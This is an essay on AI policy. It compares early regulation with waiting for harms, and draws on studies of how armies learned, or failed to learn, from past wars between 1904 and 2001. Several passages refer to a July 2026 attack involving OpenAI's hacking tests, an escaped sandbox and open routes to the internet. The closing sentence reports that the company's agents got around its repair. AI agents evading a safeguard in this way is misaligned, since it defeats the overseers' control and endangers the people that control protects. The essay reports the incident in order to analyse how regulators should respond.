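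Chisholm wants lawmakers to start with existing law, wait until experience reveals a harm it can't reach, and then fill that gap. The weakness of this approach is that each new rule would respond to the latest harm. Dickinson and Frazier can answer that a standard like reasonable care covers failures nobody has thought of, and California's suit against OpenAI may test that answer. But the state sued four months after the attack, and Amodei fears a far worse one between about March and September 2027. A court order might come too late, and few companies could pay for damage on the scale he describes. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

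Some simple arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year. A rule written before anyone has seen such a disaster is clumsy and cuts the chance to 7%. A rule written after the first one is much better and cuts it to 2% from the next year on. Over ten years, the options compare like this:

| Policy | Chance of at least one disaster | Average number of disasters |
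| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, then write the better rule | 65% | 0.72 |
| Write the early rule and never change it | 52% | 0.70 |
| Write the early rule, then replace it with the better one | 52% | 0.57 |
| Write an early rule that turns out useless and never change it | 65% | 1.00 |

Waiting does about as well as a clumsy early rule that nobody ever changes, and it costs industry less in the meantime. An early rule that legislators can replace does best, and a useless one they can't replace does worst, which is why Dickinson and Frazier care so much about how hard rules are to change. But if a single disaster would be too large to recover from, the choice depends on the chance of having one, and the average outcome hardly matters. In that case even the clumsy rule beats waiting, unless its other harms outweigh the reduction in risk.

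### Where the views part

Four questions of fact divide these views:

1. Does studying the last failure cause fixation? Murray's account implies that the armies that examined the last war most honestly should have done best in the next one. If they did worse, wider incident reporting could make AI rules narrower.
2. Do regulators fixate after a disaster? If they usually respond with broad rules, waiting is less dangerous than it looks, provided the first disaster is survivable.
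3. Do AI failures repeat? If the next failure usually resembles an earlier one, incident reports are worth a lot, and so are rules fitted to the last incident. If it usually doesn't, general measures such as Amodei's become more attractive.
4. Can institutions foresee a new kind of failure well enough to prepare for it? Chisholm thinks they usually can't. Amodei needs them to manage it at least roughly, and a limit on capability needs less foresight than most rules, since it assumes only that more capable systems are more dangerous.

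## What armies did with the lessons of 1904 to 1918

Murray expected the armies that studied the last war hardest to have the best records in the next one. If studying the last war makes an army worse at the next, those armies should have the worst records. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which Europe's armies watched closely, and the First World War, which they fought, allow a rough test. In the cases below, study was "honest" if officers examined failures as well as successes and changed what they taught as a result, and "selective" if they mostly collected support for what they already believed.

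### What the observers saw in Manchuria

Russia and Japan fought over Manchuria and Korea with machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and quick-firing artillery, and all the great powers sent officers to watch. Britain, Japan's ally, tried harder to learn from this war than from any earlier foreign war. According to Towle (1998), in *Aspects of the Russo Japanese War*, its forces sent very senior officers and produced three official histories.

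One new method was indirect fire. Gunners hid their guns behind a hill and fired at targets they couldn't see, while an observer with a better view told them where the shells were landing. A gun in the open could not hit back at a hidden one and would probably not last long against it.

Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, thinks the observers identified almost every tactical lesson of the war but their armies mostly ignored those lessons. In his main example, described by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, younger British officers wanted to adopt indirect fire, and senior officers, who thought it a less honorable way to fight, overruled them. One opponent of indirect fire, John Headlam, commanded the guns of a British division at Le Cateau in northern France on August 26, 1914. He placed five brigades of guns in exposed positions, 50 to 200 meters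 from the infantry's front line. When two battery commanders moved their guns under cover, Headlam ordered them back. The Germans bombarded the position for eight hours and won the battle.

Boff (2019), in *Two Battles at Le Cateau, 1914 and 1918*, gives a somewhat larger distance, 200 to 400 yards, and notes that the British corps got away and continued its retreat relatively undisturbed. But he confirms that the guns stood mainly on the forward slopes of the ridge. When the corps wrote up its lessons from August and September, it stressed staying out of sight on the far side of a hill. So a few weeks of fighting changed British practice more than nine years of reports had. Headlam, who helped modernize the artillery in 1915, also wrote the regiment's official history, which says that indirect fire had been impractical before the war.

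Infantry and cavalry officers resisted too. British observers with both armies reported that the infantry had begun to spread out to survive machine-gun fire, which matched what the British had learned in the Boer War of 1899–1902. Conservatives replied that the Japanese had won through courage and by outflanking the Russians. Towle writes that this view gradually prevailed and that British tactics became more old-fashioned as the war receded. Most observers blamed the absence of cavalry charges on poor cavalry or unsuitable ground, and Britain reintroduced the lance in 1907. General Montagu Gerard, who watched from the Russian side, foresaw the direction of warfare better than many of his colleagues, but he died during the campaign and nobody printed his reports.

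### Did the generals ignore the war or misread it?

The military historian Rob Citino rejects this story in an article for HistoryNet. He argues that staff officers studied the reports closely and reasonably concluded that the side that kept attacking would win. At Nanshan in May 1904, the Japanese charged a fortified hill nine times and took it, losing nearly 5,000 men. Their first assault on the Russian naval base at Port Arthur failed with more than 18,000 casualties, but the base surrendered after three more. The Japanese launched almost all the attacks on land, and the Russians repeatedly retreated. Citino writes that an officer reading about this in 1910 would have resolved to be as determined as the Japanese, rather than deciding that machine guns had made attack obsolete.

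In Bailey's reading, Japanese attacks worked only where Russian morale collapsed, and the Japanese shifted during the war to tactics closer to those of German assault troops in 1917 than to those of 1914. Citino's argument therefore explains why Europe's generals still believed in attacking, but not why some of them sent infantry forward in close formation or left their guns in view when reports from Manchuria had described better methods.

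Hindsight makes the generals look worse than they were. Roads to the Great War (2020) notes that the tactical lessons of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 were more obvious after 1918 than before 1914, and that ten years of intense debate settled very little. Nordlund (2013) warns that treating that war as a list of "lessons not learned" risks interpreting it in light of what came later.

The Royal Navy drew better lessons from the same war, though not by reading the reports more fairly. Captain Pakenham, an observer on the Japanese flagship, wrote that shooting improved when each gun crew aimed for itself. Admiral John Fisher, who was then designing the battleship *Dreadnought*, accepted Pakenham's evidence that ships would fight at very long range but rejected his advice on aiming. He also dismissed the American naval historian Alfred Mahan's claim that speed mattered little. Critics could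 fairly accuse Fisher of picking the parts he liked, but he turned out to be right about aiming, because all effective naval gunnery in the First World War used central control. Brown adds in *The Russo-Japanese War* that the Admiralty tended to consider the war old-fashioned, yet studied the detailed reports closely and usually acted quickly when it saw a need.

Other armies also sometimes learned from foreign wars. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, traces Germany's lead in heavy field artillery in 1914 to the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, in which light guns had failed to destroy improvised earthworks. The US Army sent Lieutenant Sherman Miles to the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, but according to the Modern War Institute's *Lessons Never Learned*, his clear and accurate reports on trenches, aircraft and indirect fire made much less impression than the reports from Manchuria.

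### Germany's 57 committees

After losing the First World War, the German army carried out the most thorough study of it. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the General Staff, set up 57 committees under some of the army's most senior and experienced officers. He wanted short reports while memories were fresh, and he gave every committee the same four questions:

1. What situations came up in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
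2. How well did the army's pre-war ideas cope with them?
3. What new guidelines had come out of the use of new weapons?
4. Which new problems still had no solution?

These questions were good because they made officers look for places where their old ideas had failed. The last one also stopped the committees from assuming the war had provided all the answers.

*Lessons From The Last War* (Hecht 2012) explains how the Germans moved from trench warfare to fast tank attacks. In 1918 their infantry broke through the Allied lines using new tactics, but they had no fast force to exploit the gap before the enemy closed it. Tanks had both firepower and speed. Germany also could not win a long war against richer neighbors, so it needed a way to win a short one. It therefore developed a doctrine of combined arms, in which tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft work together. An armored division would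 attack with 300 to 400 tanks on a front of no more than 2 to 4 kilometers, too many for the few anti-tank guns in its path to stop.

The Germans kept testing these ideas. They experimented with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains in the winter of 1921–22, and Seeckt circulated the report throughout the army while admitting that much about the tactics was still unclear. The Treaty of Versailles limited their weapons, so they covered cars with plywood to stand in for tanks. After beating Poland in 1939, they looked for what had gone wrong. One finding, reported in *A Policy of Defeat* (Campbell and McIntyre, 2018), was that infantry in trucks could not keep up with tanks across country.

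The study had large gaps, however. Megargee (2020), in *Blind Spots in the German Army's Interwar Modernization*, finds no serious discussion of supply in the post-war studies or later manuals. In the spring of 1918, German troops had advanced into positions their supply system could not support, and had overlooked the railway hubs the British depended on. The army also never questioned the invasion of Belgium in 1914, which brought Britain into the war, or the unrestricted submarine campaign of 1917, which brought in the United States. Its leaders thought of strategy as winning battles and expected the rest to follow. Murray agrees that the army neglected strategy and supply, and adds intelligence. Germany had planned for a war in Central Europe but ended up fighting from Russia to North Africa.

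Campbell and McIntyre disagree with Megargee and credit the Germans with studying both sides of strategic as well as tactical questions. Megargee's account is more convincing because he names specific decisions that the army failed to examine.

These gaps arose because of who answered Seeckt's questions. A committee could easily have answered the first one by saying that nobody had planned for Britain and America to join the war. But the officers were experts in battle, and the problems they found were about fighting battles. An inquiry into an AI incident could go wrong in the same way if it consisted entirely of security engineers. They would probably find the flaw in the sandbox, but might never ask whether the company should have run the test.

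### France and the defeat of 1940

French officers studied the First World War more narrowly. According to Campbell and McIntyre, they never studied it comprehensively, concentrating instead on a few carefully chosen French victories from 1918. From these the War College developed the "methodical battle", in which units moved between fixed lines on a strict timetable, behind heavy artillery fire and under tight control from above. An army that fought this way didn't need to communicate quickly, and France spent only 0.15% of its army budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939.

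Sometime between 1935 and 1937 (accounts differ), General Maurice Gamelin ordered officers to get the high command's approval for anything they published. One French officer later recalled that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940". Outside evidence made little difference, and many French officers thought the Spanish Civil War had confirmed their doctrine, according to the historian Robert Doughty, whom Murray quotes.

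In May 1940 the Germans broke through and won within weeks. Campbell and McIntyre write that the French tanks were better than the German ones, and they blame the defeat on how the French used them.

Two historians think this account is unfair to France. Hecht points out that the French had built more tanks than anyone else in the First World War and knew what tanks could do. They became cautious because they had studied newer anti-tank guns and expected them to beat tanks. This forecast about future weapons later proved partly right. France had placed only 2 to 10 anti-tank guns on each kilometer of front, but in 1943 the Soviet army stopped a large German tank offensive with 30 to 70 guns and dug-in tanks per kilometer, to a depth of 20 to 30 kilometers. From 1942 the Allies broke through German lines at the pace of their artillery, much as French manuals had recommended.

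The Maginot Line also worked better than its reputation suggests. The historian Alan Allport argues that France never expected the line to defeat Germany by itself (extract in the Maxwell School's *Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France's Maginot Line*, 2025). It was meant to push a German attack away from French industry and into Belgium, where the French army would meet it. The Germans did attack through the Low Countries, and they never took the line by frontal assault. Allport adds that the line cost much less than modernizing the French battle fleet, which contributed nothing to the country's defense.

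These revisions make it harder to say that France simply prepared for the last war. But its doctrine was meant to win a long war, and France lost in six weeks, which it had reason to think might happen. Germany's fast campaign in Poland eight months earlier was a precursor event, and Campbell and McIntyre say French commanders dismissed intelligence about a possible attack through the Ardennes forest. By the test for fixation, French doctrine does badly on omission but less badly on copying, since part of it came from thinking about new weapons.

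The French system also left few people free to point out the omission, because officers needed permission to disagree in print. Any army could have made a wrong forecast about anti-tank guns, but this restriction made the mistake last longer.

### Two readings of Gallipoli

In 1915 British, French and imperial troops landed on the Gallipoli peninsula in Turkey and withdrew months later without reaching their objectives. Most of the world's officers concluded that a modern army could no longer land on a defended coast. Murray says Britain's military schools studied Gallipoli only to prove this point. In 1938 Admiral Andrew Cunningham reported that the Admiralty could not imagine any particular landing taking place, so it would not spend much on training equipment for one.

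The US Marine Corps studied Gallipoli by asking what the attackers could have done differently. Murray calls its schools at Quantico, Virginia, the only place in the world that did so. Between the mid-1920s and the 1930s, the share of the curriculum spent on landings rose from 25% to 60%. The Corps once stopped classes for five months so that officers could write a landing manual, which it had by 1934. Marines then used exercises with the fleet to try landings by day and night, smoke screens, feints, concentrated assaults and many small infiltrations. The manual became the basis for landings in the Pacific and Europe during the Second World War.

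The Marines wanted landings to be possible about as much as the British wanted them to be impossible. They were a small service that fought on land and needed a job the army wasn't already doing, and Murray says they took up landings partly to survive as an organization. The navy was also planning for a war with Japan, in which it would have to capture island bases. But the Marines' belief that landings could work led them to run exercises, which could have shown that they were wrong, whereas people who believe landings are impossible have no reason to try one.

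Studying one failure can therefore lead either to a ban or to better methods. Someone who looked only at the outcome of the July 2026 attack might conclude that companies should never test how well a model can hack. Asking what could have gone differently would lead them to examine the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in June and the routes to the internet they left open.

### The US Army and its airmen

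The other large study of the First World War came from the headquarters of General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France. Murray considers it good work, and it gave the army sound regulations in the early 1920s. But Congress and successive presidents provided little money, and the army's small garrisons were scattered too widely across the country for major exercises until war had broken out in Europe. Promotion went by seniority, so talented officers had no advantage. Despite the sound regulations, American soldiers ended up learning in battle how to combine tanks, infantry and artillery, with heavy losses.

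Most officers of the US Army Air Corps went to the other extreme. They thought past wars were irrelevant to air warfare and expected new technology to solve any difficulty. They planned against what Murray calls a generic opponent rather than a particular enemy. They believed that bombers flying high and aiming precisely could destroy a few vital points in an enemy's "industrial web". They assumed that the bombers would meet no serious defenses and that the enemy could not adapt.

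The American airmen used their own country's economy as a model to work out which points were vital, but Germany's economy had quite different weaknesses. They also watched nearly three years of fighting in Europe before they joined in. The Battle of Britain confirmed the First World War's lesson that bombing depends on first winning control of the air, but the airmen decided that this did not apply to American aircraft. In 1943 they lost 60 bombers in a raid on the German town of Schweinfurt and 60 more in a second raid before their leaders accepted that it did. After they adapted, their bombing contributed a good deal to destroying Germany's war economy.

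The German air force planned from a close study of the last war and prepared for a wider range of work, including support for ground troops. The Air Corps did not fixate on the last war at all, but it still missed the failure that mattered most, because it planned against an imaginary enemy that suited its weapons instead of using evidence from the past.

The same risk applies to rules against AI disasters that nobody has seen, since rule-writers may imagine the kind of system their rules would stop. Amodei's argument for early limits is less exposed to this risk because it starts from a real attack.

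### The cases side by side

The German army appears twice because it studied some subjects and neglected others.

| Kind of study | Case | What officers taught | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | German army on battlefield methods, 1914–18 | Fast attacks with combined arms | Quick victories early in the Second World War |
| Honest | US Marines on Gallipoli | Landings can work with the right methods | Successful landings in the Pacific |
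| Honest | US Army on 1917–18 | Sound regulations, with few large exercises | Learned combined arms in battle at great cost |
| Selective | Royal Navy on 1904–05 | Long range, speed and central control of guns | Suited naval fighting in 1914–18 |
| Selective | British Army on 1904–05 | Guns in the open, older infantry tactics | Costly fighting in 1914, then rapid change |
| Selective | French army on 1918 | Slow battle under central control | Defeat within weeks in 1940 |
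| Selective | British forces on Gallipoli | Landings on a defended coast are impossible | Little equipment or training for landings in the late 1930s |
| Little or none | German army on strategy and supply | Win battles and the rest will follow | A long war that Germany could not supply or win |
| Little or none | US Army Air Corps on past air war | Precision bombing without control of the air | Heavy losses in 1943, then adaptation |

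Two of the three honest studies led to a good result, compared with one of the four selective ones and neither of the last two. That favors Murray over the old saying, since no army in the table seems to have failed by studying the last war too carefully. The French army is the best candidate for one trapped by the last war, but it studied only a few of that war's battles.

But the evidence is thin. If the kind of study made no difference and the three good results fell at random among the nine cases, the honest group would still get at least two of them about 23% of the time. The pattern also depends on how one counts Germany. If it is a single case of honest study that ended in defeat, only two good results remain among eight cases, and the honest group would get at least one of them by chance about 64% of the time.

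### Other reasons for caution

Historians know these cases because the outcomes were famous. The table leaves out armies that studied their last war badly but never had to fight another, and armies that studied it well but lost for lack of money. Murray warned that people who work backwards from an event like the German breakthrough in 1940 easily pick out the decisions that led there, but tend to leave out the accidents and arguments. He is the main source for about half of the table, so his judgments run through much of it.

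Historians may call a study "honest" because they know who later won. Evidence that was visible at the time can reduce this problem, such as whether the study covered defeats, whether exercises could prove the doctrine wrong, and whether officers could disagree in public. Seeckt's questions and Gamelin's order are evidence of this kind because both predate the events of 1940.

Almost every army's doctrine also failed somewhere. A blog post on HistoryNet lists American tank units that were supposed to avoid fighting other tanks, light British tanks that could not survive heavy combat, and a Soviet army that had planned for deep advances but spent most of its first two campaigning seasons retreating. The Germans had trained for short campaigns but had to fight a long war. With so many failures to choose from, a historian can usually find a flaw in doctrine to explain any defeat. The post concludes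 that all armies prepare for the last war to some extent, and that the real problem is misjudging the next one.

Winning may make honest study harder, and Hecht's article describes a later pair of armies that fits this idea. After its tanks won the 1967 war, Israel gave them an even larger role and planned to use less infantry and artillery. Egypt, which had lost, accepted that it could not match Israel in mobile fighting and planned a short advance behind a dense belt of anti-tank weapons. In 1973 the first Israeli armored division to counterattack lost two-thirds of its tanks in 18 hours. But as with France, the obvious lesson is weaker once the rest of the war is included. Israel recovered and eventually broke through with a force built mostly around tanks, and Hecht argues that a force with more infantry and fewer tanks would probably have done worse.

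### Why the officers of 1919 had an easier task

Murray argues that the quality of study is only part of the explanation, because nearly every major change in warfare of 1939–45 had appeared in some form by November 1918. The only exception he found was airborne troops, and the American airman Billy Mitchell had already suggested using paratroopers. Britain's air defense system of 1918 lacked little besides radar, and Air Marshal Hugh Dowding built on it to defend the country in 1940. Bailey (2015), in *The First World War and the birth of modern warfare*, goes further, arguing that the tanks and aircraft of the Second World War only improved on a model from 1917–18, when armies learned to plan their operations around indirect fire deep into enemy territory.

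Officers before 1914 had much less evidence to work from. Their model was the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, a quick German victory that Murray attributes more to Bismarck's diplomacy and French incompetence than to the Prussian army. Over the following four decades came the telephone, the internal combustion engine, smokeless powder, high-explosive shells and barbed wire. These inventions didn't take Europe's armies by surprise, because military journals discussed them seriously, but officers couldn't see how they would work together in armies of millions. Most experts also told them that modern societies could not bear a long war, which discouraged them from planning for one. Many officers ignored the journals, and for years the German army's annual exercises ended with a cavalry charge led by the Kaiser.

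Bailey thinks the war in Manchuria gave clear signs of what was coming, while Murray says the implications of industrial change were clear to nobody. Both could be right, because particular methods were knowable before 1914 even though the shape of the whole war wasn't. Murray describes a German brigade at Gerdauen in East Prussia in September 1914 that spread out, coordinated with its artillery and lost only 2% of its men. One of its reserve companies attacked in the old way and lost more than half.

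In his 2002 lectures, Murray thought his own time looked more like the years before 1914, because technology was changing society so fast and no major opponent was in sight. AI is also changing fast in 2026, and nobody knows which system or which misuse will cause the next large failure. If the comparison holds, studying the July attack should still improve particular practices, such as how companies isolate and monitor their agents, much as gunners could have learned from Manchuria to hide their guns. It would help much less in predicting the overall shape of a future disaster.

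## Why some armed forces change in peacetime and others do not

Careful study alone was not enough. The US Army drew sound lessons from the First World War and still had to relearn them in battle, while the US Marines turned their study of Gallipoli into a new way of fighting. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about why peacetime forces differ in this way. Below, military innovation means major change in peacetime, and adaptation means change during a war.

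*An Army Transformed* (2010), by Lieutenant Colonel Suzanne Nielsen for the Strategic Studies Institute, gives several good reasons to expect little innovation from armed forces. Large organizations need standard procedures to coordinate people, and those procedures change slowly. Senior officers rose under the existing system and often want to keep it. Soldiers may also die if a new idea turns out to be wrong. Yet some forces have changed a great deal in peacetime, so these obstacles can be overcome.

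### Pressure from politicians

The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces rarely reform themselves, because officers dislike uncertainty and keep the doctrine they know. When a rival country grows stronger, political leaders begin to fear defeat, examine their own army's plans and force it to change. They rarely know enough to write doctrine themselves, so they need a "maverick", an officer with unorthodox ideas who will work with them.

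Posen tested his explanation of military change on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. In his account, politicians stepped in to support fast armored warfare in Germany and a modern air defense system in Britain. French politicians left the army alone, and it kept its defensive doctrine. Political pressure explains the German case only partly, because Seeckt's committees and motor exercises date from around 1920, more than ten years before Hitler came to power. Posen also thought defeat could push an army to change, which explains the early German work better.

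*Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018) describes Kimberly Zisk's study of the Soviet Union after Stalin. Soviet officers revised their thinking when NATO changed its strategy, without waiting for civilians to force them to. When civilians did intervene, they achieved the most by building alliances with officers.

Deborah Avant compared the US Army in Vietnam with the British Army in the Boer War. President Kennedy wanted the US Army to get better at counterinsurgency, or fighting guerrillas who live among a population. But Congress controlled the Army's budget, and Kennedy's attempts to direct the Army failed. British officers adapted on their own initiative because politicians had rewarded officers who responded well to new threats. On this evidence, politicians may influence an army more by affecting who gets ahead in it than by giving it orders.

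### Who gets promoted

Stephen Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, rejects the idea that armies are doomed to fight the last war. He argues that change begins when respected senior officers decide that the world has changed. They form a new "theory of victory", which explains what the next war will look like and how to win it. They then create a promotion path so that young officers who master the new methods can reach high rank. The change becomes secure as those officers take over the service. Politicians can help senior officers who already want a change, but they can't make other officers respect a maverick.

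Change in peacetime is slow. Rosen's peacetime cases, all American, were amphibious warfare, which took 35 years (1905–40), aircraft carriers, which took 25 (1918–43), and the use of helicopters to move troops, which took 21 (1944–65).

Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) tested rival theories of military innovation in *Predicting Military Innovation*, a study for RAND, a research institute that works for the US military. They examined the Israeli forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay. They found support for Rosen's two conditions, senior officers who champion a new approach and careers open to reformers. They also found that serious outside threats gave states a reason to innovate, as Posen would expect. Recent failure was only possibly a factor. But all three were cases of successful innovation,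 so the study can't rule out that armies that failed to change also had senior reformers and open careers.

More recent evidence about promotion is only suggestive. Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, reports that the US Air Force offered incentives to pilots who switched to drones and created two new career fields for drone operations. The Army did something similar for cyber specialists. This is what Rosen's theory recommends, but the results will be hard to judge without a major war. An Army War College study, reported in AUSA's *Promotion Policies Stagnant, Study Says*, found that the Army's promotion incentives made it worse at tolerating mistakes and learning from them. The Army told junior officers to use their initiative, but senior officers often preferred obedience.

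Gallo thinks Rosen explains how a change spreads much better than why it starts. Rosen counts a change as a major innovation only if it creates a new combat branch or transforms an existing one, which excludes some large changes in doctrine. He also looks at one service at a time, so his account of the Army's helicopters leaves out the Marines, who had already worked out how to use them and carried out the first helicopter-borne operation in September 1951, in Korea.

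The US Army's recovery after Vietnam is a problem for both theories. In the early 1970s, books about it had titles like *The Death of the Army*, and by 1991 it was a widely admired force. According to the Strategic Studies Institute study, politicians set the budget and ended conscription, but the Army's own leaders designed the reforms, and did so without creating a new combat branch. They set up a Training and Doctrine Command with authority over most of the Army's development, so that changes to training, doctrine, personnel rules and equipment supported one another.

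The reformers prepared for a large conventional war in Europe, and the Army failed to retain what it had learned about counterinsurgency through heavy losses in Vietnam. By the test for fixation, the reformers avoided copying the last war but did poorly on omission, because they neglected guerrilla war when another one was clearly foreseeable.

### What officers can imagine

Elizabeth Kier argues that an army's culture, meaning its shared assumptions about what it is for and how it should work, determines how officers respond to limits imposed by politicians. In her main case, French politicians passed a law that shortened conscripts' service. French officers believed that short-term conscripts could not carry out new methods of attack, so they chose a defensive doctrine. Officers with different beliefs might have responded to the same law by training conscripts differently.

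The historian Douglas Porch objected that the French officers may have been right. Soldiers with less training probably are worse at complicated attacks, and if so, the doctrine was reasonable. It's generally hard to show that a belief came from culture when the evidence available at the time also supported it. Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their tests because they thought it had little predictive power.

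Gallo gives culture a smaller role, arguing that a change in the threat explains when an army changes, while its culture helps explain which of the possible changes it picks. Andrew Krepinevich's account of Vietnam fits this view well. The US Army expected to fight conventional wars with heavy firepower, and it kept fighting that way against guerrillas. Culture can also help an army change. Murray credits the interwar German army with a habit of critical examination that helped it keep learning.

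### American doctrine from 1945 to 2001

Most of these theories rely heavily on evidence from the years between the world wars. That period may have been unusual because officers could build on what they had seen by 1918. Gallo, a US Army officer, therefore compared the Army and the Marine Corps over a later and longer period.

The Army changed its doctrine five times between 1945 and 2001, and only one of those changes came during a war. Three changed how it planned to fight. In the 1950s it reorganized its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, in 1976 it adopted a doctrine for Europe called Active Defense, and in the 1980s it replaced that with a more aggressive one called AirLand Battle. The other two, for counterinsurgency in the 1960s and for peacekeeping and similar missions in the 1990s, changed the manuals much more than they changed the Army itself. The Marines made two major changes,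 first planning to land troops by helicopter and later adopting a doctrine of rapid maneuver.

Gallo concludes that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for major change. Most of the major changes happened with little of it, and when Kennedy pressed hard for counterinsurgency, the Army made only superficial changes. Kennedy's was one of four major civilian interventions that Gallo counts in the US armed forces over about a century, and the other three changed how the forces were organized.

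Changes in the outside threat had the largest effect, especially when they put a service's future in doubt. After 1945 many people thought nuclear weapons had made ground troops irrelevant, and the Army's new divisions were partly a response to that view. But those divisions could not have survived hundreds of nuclear explosions. The Marines constantly worried that the Army would absorb them, and they used new doctrines to keep the support of Congress. So a service that changes mainly to show it is needed can change often and still not prepare well.

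Gallo's comparison is good evidence that politicians don't have to force every change, but it doesn't show that officers would have changed as much if nobody could have forced them. Gallo also found that services change early when they expect politicians to step in, because they want to control the result. If so, fear of intervention causes some of the change that Posen attributed to intervention itself, and a count of actual interventions will miss that effect. Posen similarly wrote in 2016 that armed forces can use doctrine to reduce the risk of civilian interference. Gallo's comparison also covers only two services from the same country.

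### Change from the front line

In 2006 Adam Grissom reviewed the research and sorted it into four schools, which explain change by relations between civilians and the military, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, or culture (summarized in Griffin, *Military Innovation Studies*, 2017). Grissom objected that all four look at change from the top. Change sometimes starts with soldiers. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, German gunners used an 88-millimeter anti-aircraft gun against tanks. A German army review in 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose, but it later became a famous anti-tank weapon.

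The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave researchers many more cases. In their book *Adaptation Under Fire*, David Barno, a retired general, and Nora Bensahel argue that American soldiers and junior commanders adapted well while the Army as an institution adapted poorly. In a review of the book, also titled *Adaptation Under Fire*, Greenwald (2021) highlights two colonels who applied counterinsurgency methods in the Iraqi cities of Ramadi and Tal Afar about a year before the Army published its new manual on the subject. General David Petraeus produced the manual in record time by bypassing the Army's bureaucracy. Meanwhile, the Army and Marines were slow to accept the MRAP, a heavily armored truck built to protect soldiers from mines and roadside bombs.

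Frank Hoffman's *Mars Adapting* explains why some lessons travel upward more easily than others. The Strategy Bridge's *Learning in Conflict #Reviewing Mars Adapting* sets out the distinction he borrows from the management scholar Chris Argyris:

- In single-loop learning, an organization adjusts its routines but keeps its basic assumptions. A unit that changes its patrol routes after an ambush is doing this.
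- In double-loop learning, the organization questions the assumptions themselves. The same unit might ask whether patrols are the right way to protect the town.

Hoffman studied the US Navy in the Pacific, the Air Force in Korea, the Army in Vietnam and the Marines in Iraq. Leaders generally accepted single-loop changes. Double-loop changes were much harder, and two of them, adopting the MRAP and trying to win over the population in Vietnam, needed pressure from outside the service.

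Research meant to correct Posen's emphasis on the top unexpectedly supports him, because it found that outsiders matter most when a change threatens what a service believes about itself. This also fits Kennedy's failure with the Army, since counterinsurgency was the kind of change it least wanted and pressure alone wasn't enough.

Griffin also describes work by Sergio Catignani on the British Army in Afghanistan, which suggests that when soldiers solve a problem well themselves, the institution has less reason to learn from it. Armed forces can also lose lessons after a war. The US Air Force discarded what it had learned in Korea because it regarded that war as an exception. Hoffman's cases are all American, and the United States was fighting limited wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, so an army fighting for national survival might learn differently.

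### What the theories predict for an AI regulator

None of these scholars wrote about AI regulators, so the predictions here are extrapolations.

| Source of change | What would make the regulator change | Likely weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political pressure | Legislators fear a disaster and overrule the agency, with help from an expert inside it | They act on the danger they have just seen |
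| Promotion | Senior officials let staff who study new risks rise to the top jobs | It can take decades |
| Culture | New leaders or recruits change what the agency thinks its job is | Staff treat unfamiliar failures as familiar ones |
| Rivalry | Another agency threatens to take over its work | New rules may be mostly for show |
| Front line | Inspectors and engineers report that a rule isn't working | A good local repair hides the problem from the top |

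Posen's theory gives the most reason to expect legislators to fixate on the last incident. Politicians in the 1930s could see a rival's army growing before it attacked anyone. Legislators who watch only for AI incidents get no such warning, so they will tend to step in after the damage and target whatever caused it. They could instead monitor what AI systems can do, which is the closest equivalent to counting an enemy's tanks and is the kind of evidence that capability limits rely on.

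On Rosen's theory, whether an agency prepares for failures that haven't happened yet depends mainly on whether its staff can build careers by studying them. If it promotes people mainly for enforcing existing rules, ambitious staff will avoid studying such failures. A new agency has an advantage because it has no older generation to replace, and it could create a career path for this work at the start.

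Kier's theory suggests that it matters a lot which agency gets the job. The staff of a cybersecurity agency, which the AI Kill Switch Act would put in charge, would probably understand an attack like the one on Hugging Face very well, but might be slow to take an interest in a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A small budget could have the same effect as short conscription had in France, because officials who believe they can only check paperwork will write rules that require paperwork.

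Gallo found that the Army and the Marines each wanted a job that was clearly theirs, and neither wanted to specialize in guerrilla wars. Two rival AI agencies might likewise compete for the most prestigious risks and leave another uncovered. An agency that expects new legislation might also rename its existing programs to look up to date. Rosen doesn't count a new manual as innovation if the organization works as before. Regulators should be judged the same way, by whether their inspectors' daily work has changed.

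The events at OpenAI closely fit the research on adaptation. The company's narrow repair in early July 2026 was single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would have meant asking whether OpenAI should run such tests at all with some safeguards switched off. Because the repair ended the immediate trouble, the company's leaders had less reason to ask that question.

### Where the comparison fails

Regulators share many of the obstacles that armies face, since both are large government organizations that depend on politicians for their money and goals and prepare for rare events with little feedback. According to a Niskanen Center article, Posen thinks armed forces face more uncertainty than other agencies, partly because they have so few chances to practice realistically. A regulator does much of its work every day and soon finds out whether companies file their reports, so the comparison fits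 rare disasters better than routine enforcement.

The remedies carry over less well, because a regulator governs other organizations. A general who wants troops to hide their guns can order it and watch them do it, while a regulator has to write a rule and the company then has to change. Most of the people who see a new failure first also work for the company. A British soldier in Afghanistan could report to an officer in the same army, but lawyers, trade secrets and a possible fine separate OpenAI's engineers from the government. This makes the front-line theory the hardest one to apply, even though it describes what happened at OpenAI well.

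Armies also have more freedom to change themselves than regulators do. The US Army rewrote its doctrine repeatedly without a new law. An agency may lack the legal power to cover a new kind of failure, and then the legislature has to act, whatever the agency's staff think. Gallo's finding that civilian intervention wasn't necessary may therefore not hold for regulators, and Posen's argument that it was could fit them better than it fits armies. Rulemaking authority would give a regulator more of the army's freedom.

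An army that falls behind an enemy eventually loses battles, whereas a regulator with outdated rules mostly faces pressure from industry. Companies that find the old rules easy to satisfy have little reason to complain. But most companies don't want a disaster, so a regulator can expect some cooperation from them, which an army can't expect from its enemy. Criminals behave more like an enemy, as did OpenAI's agents in July when they got around the company's repair.

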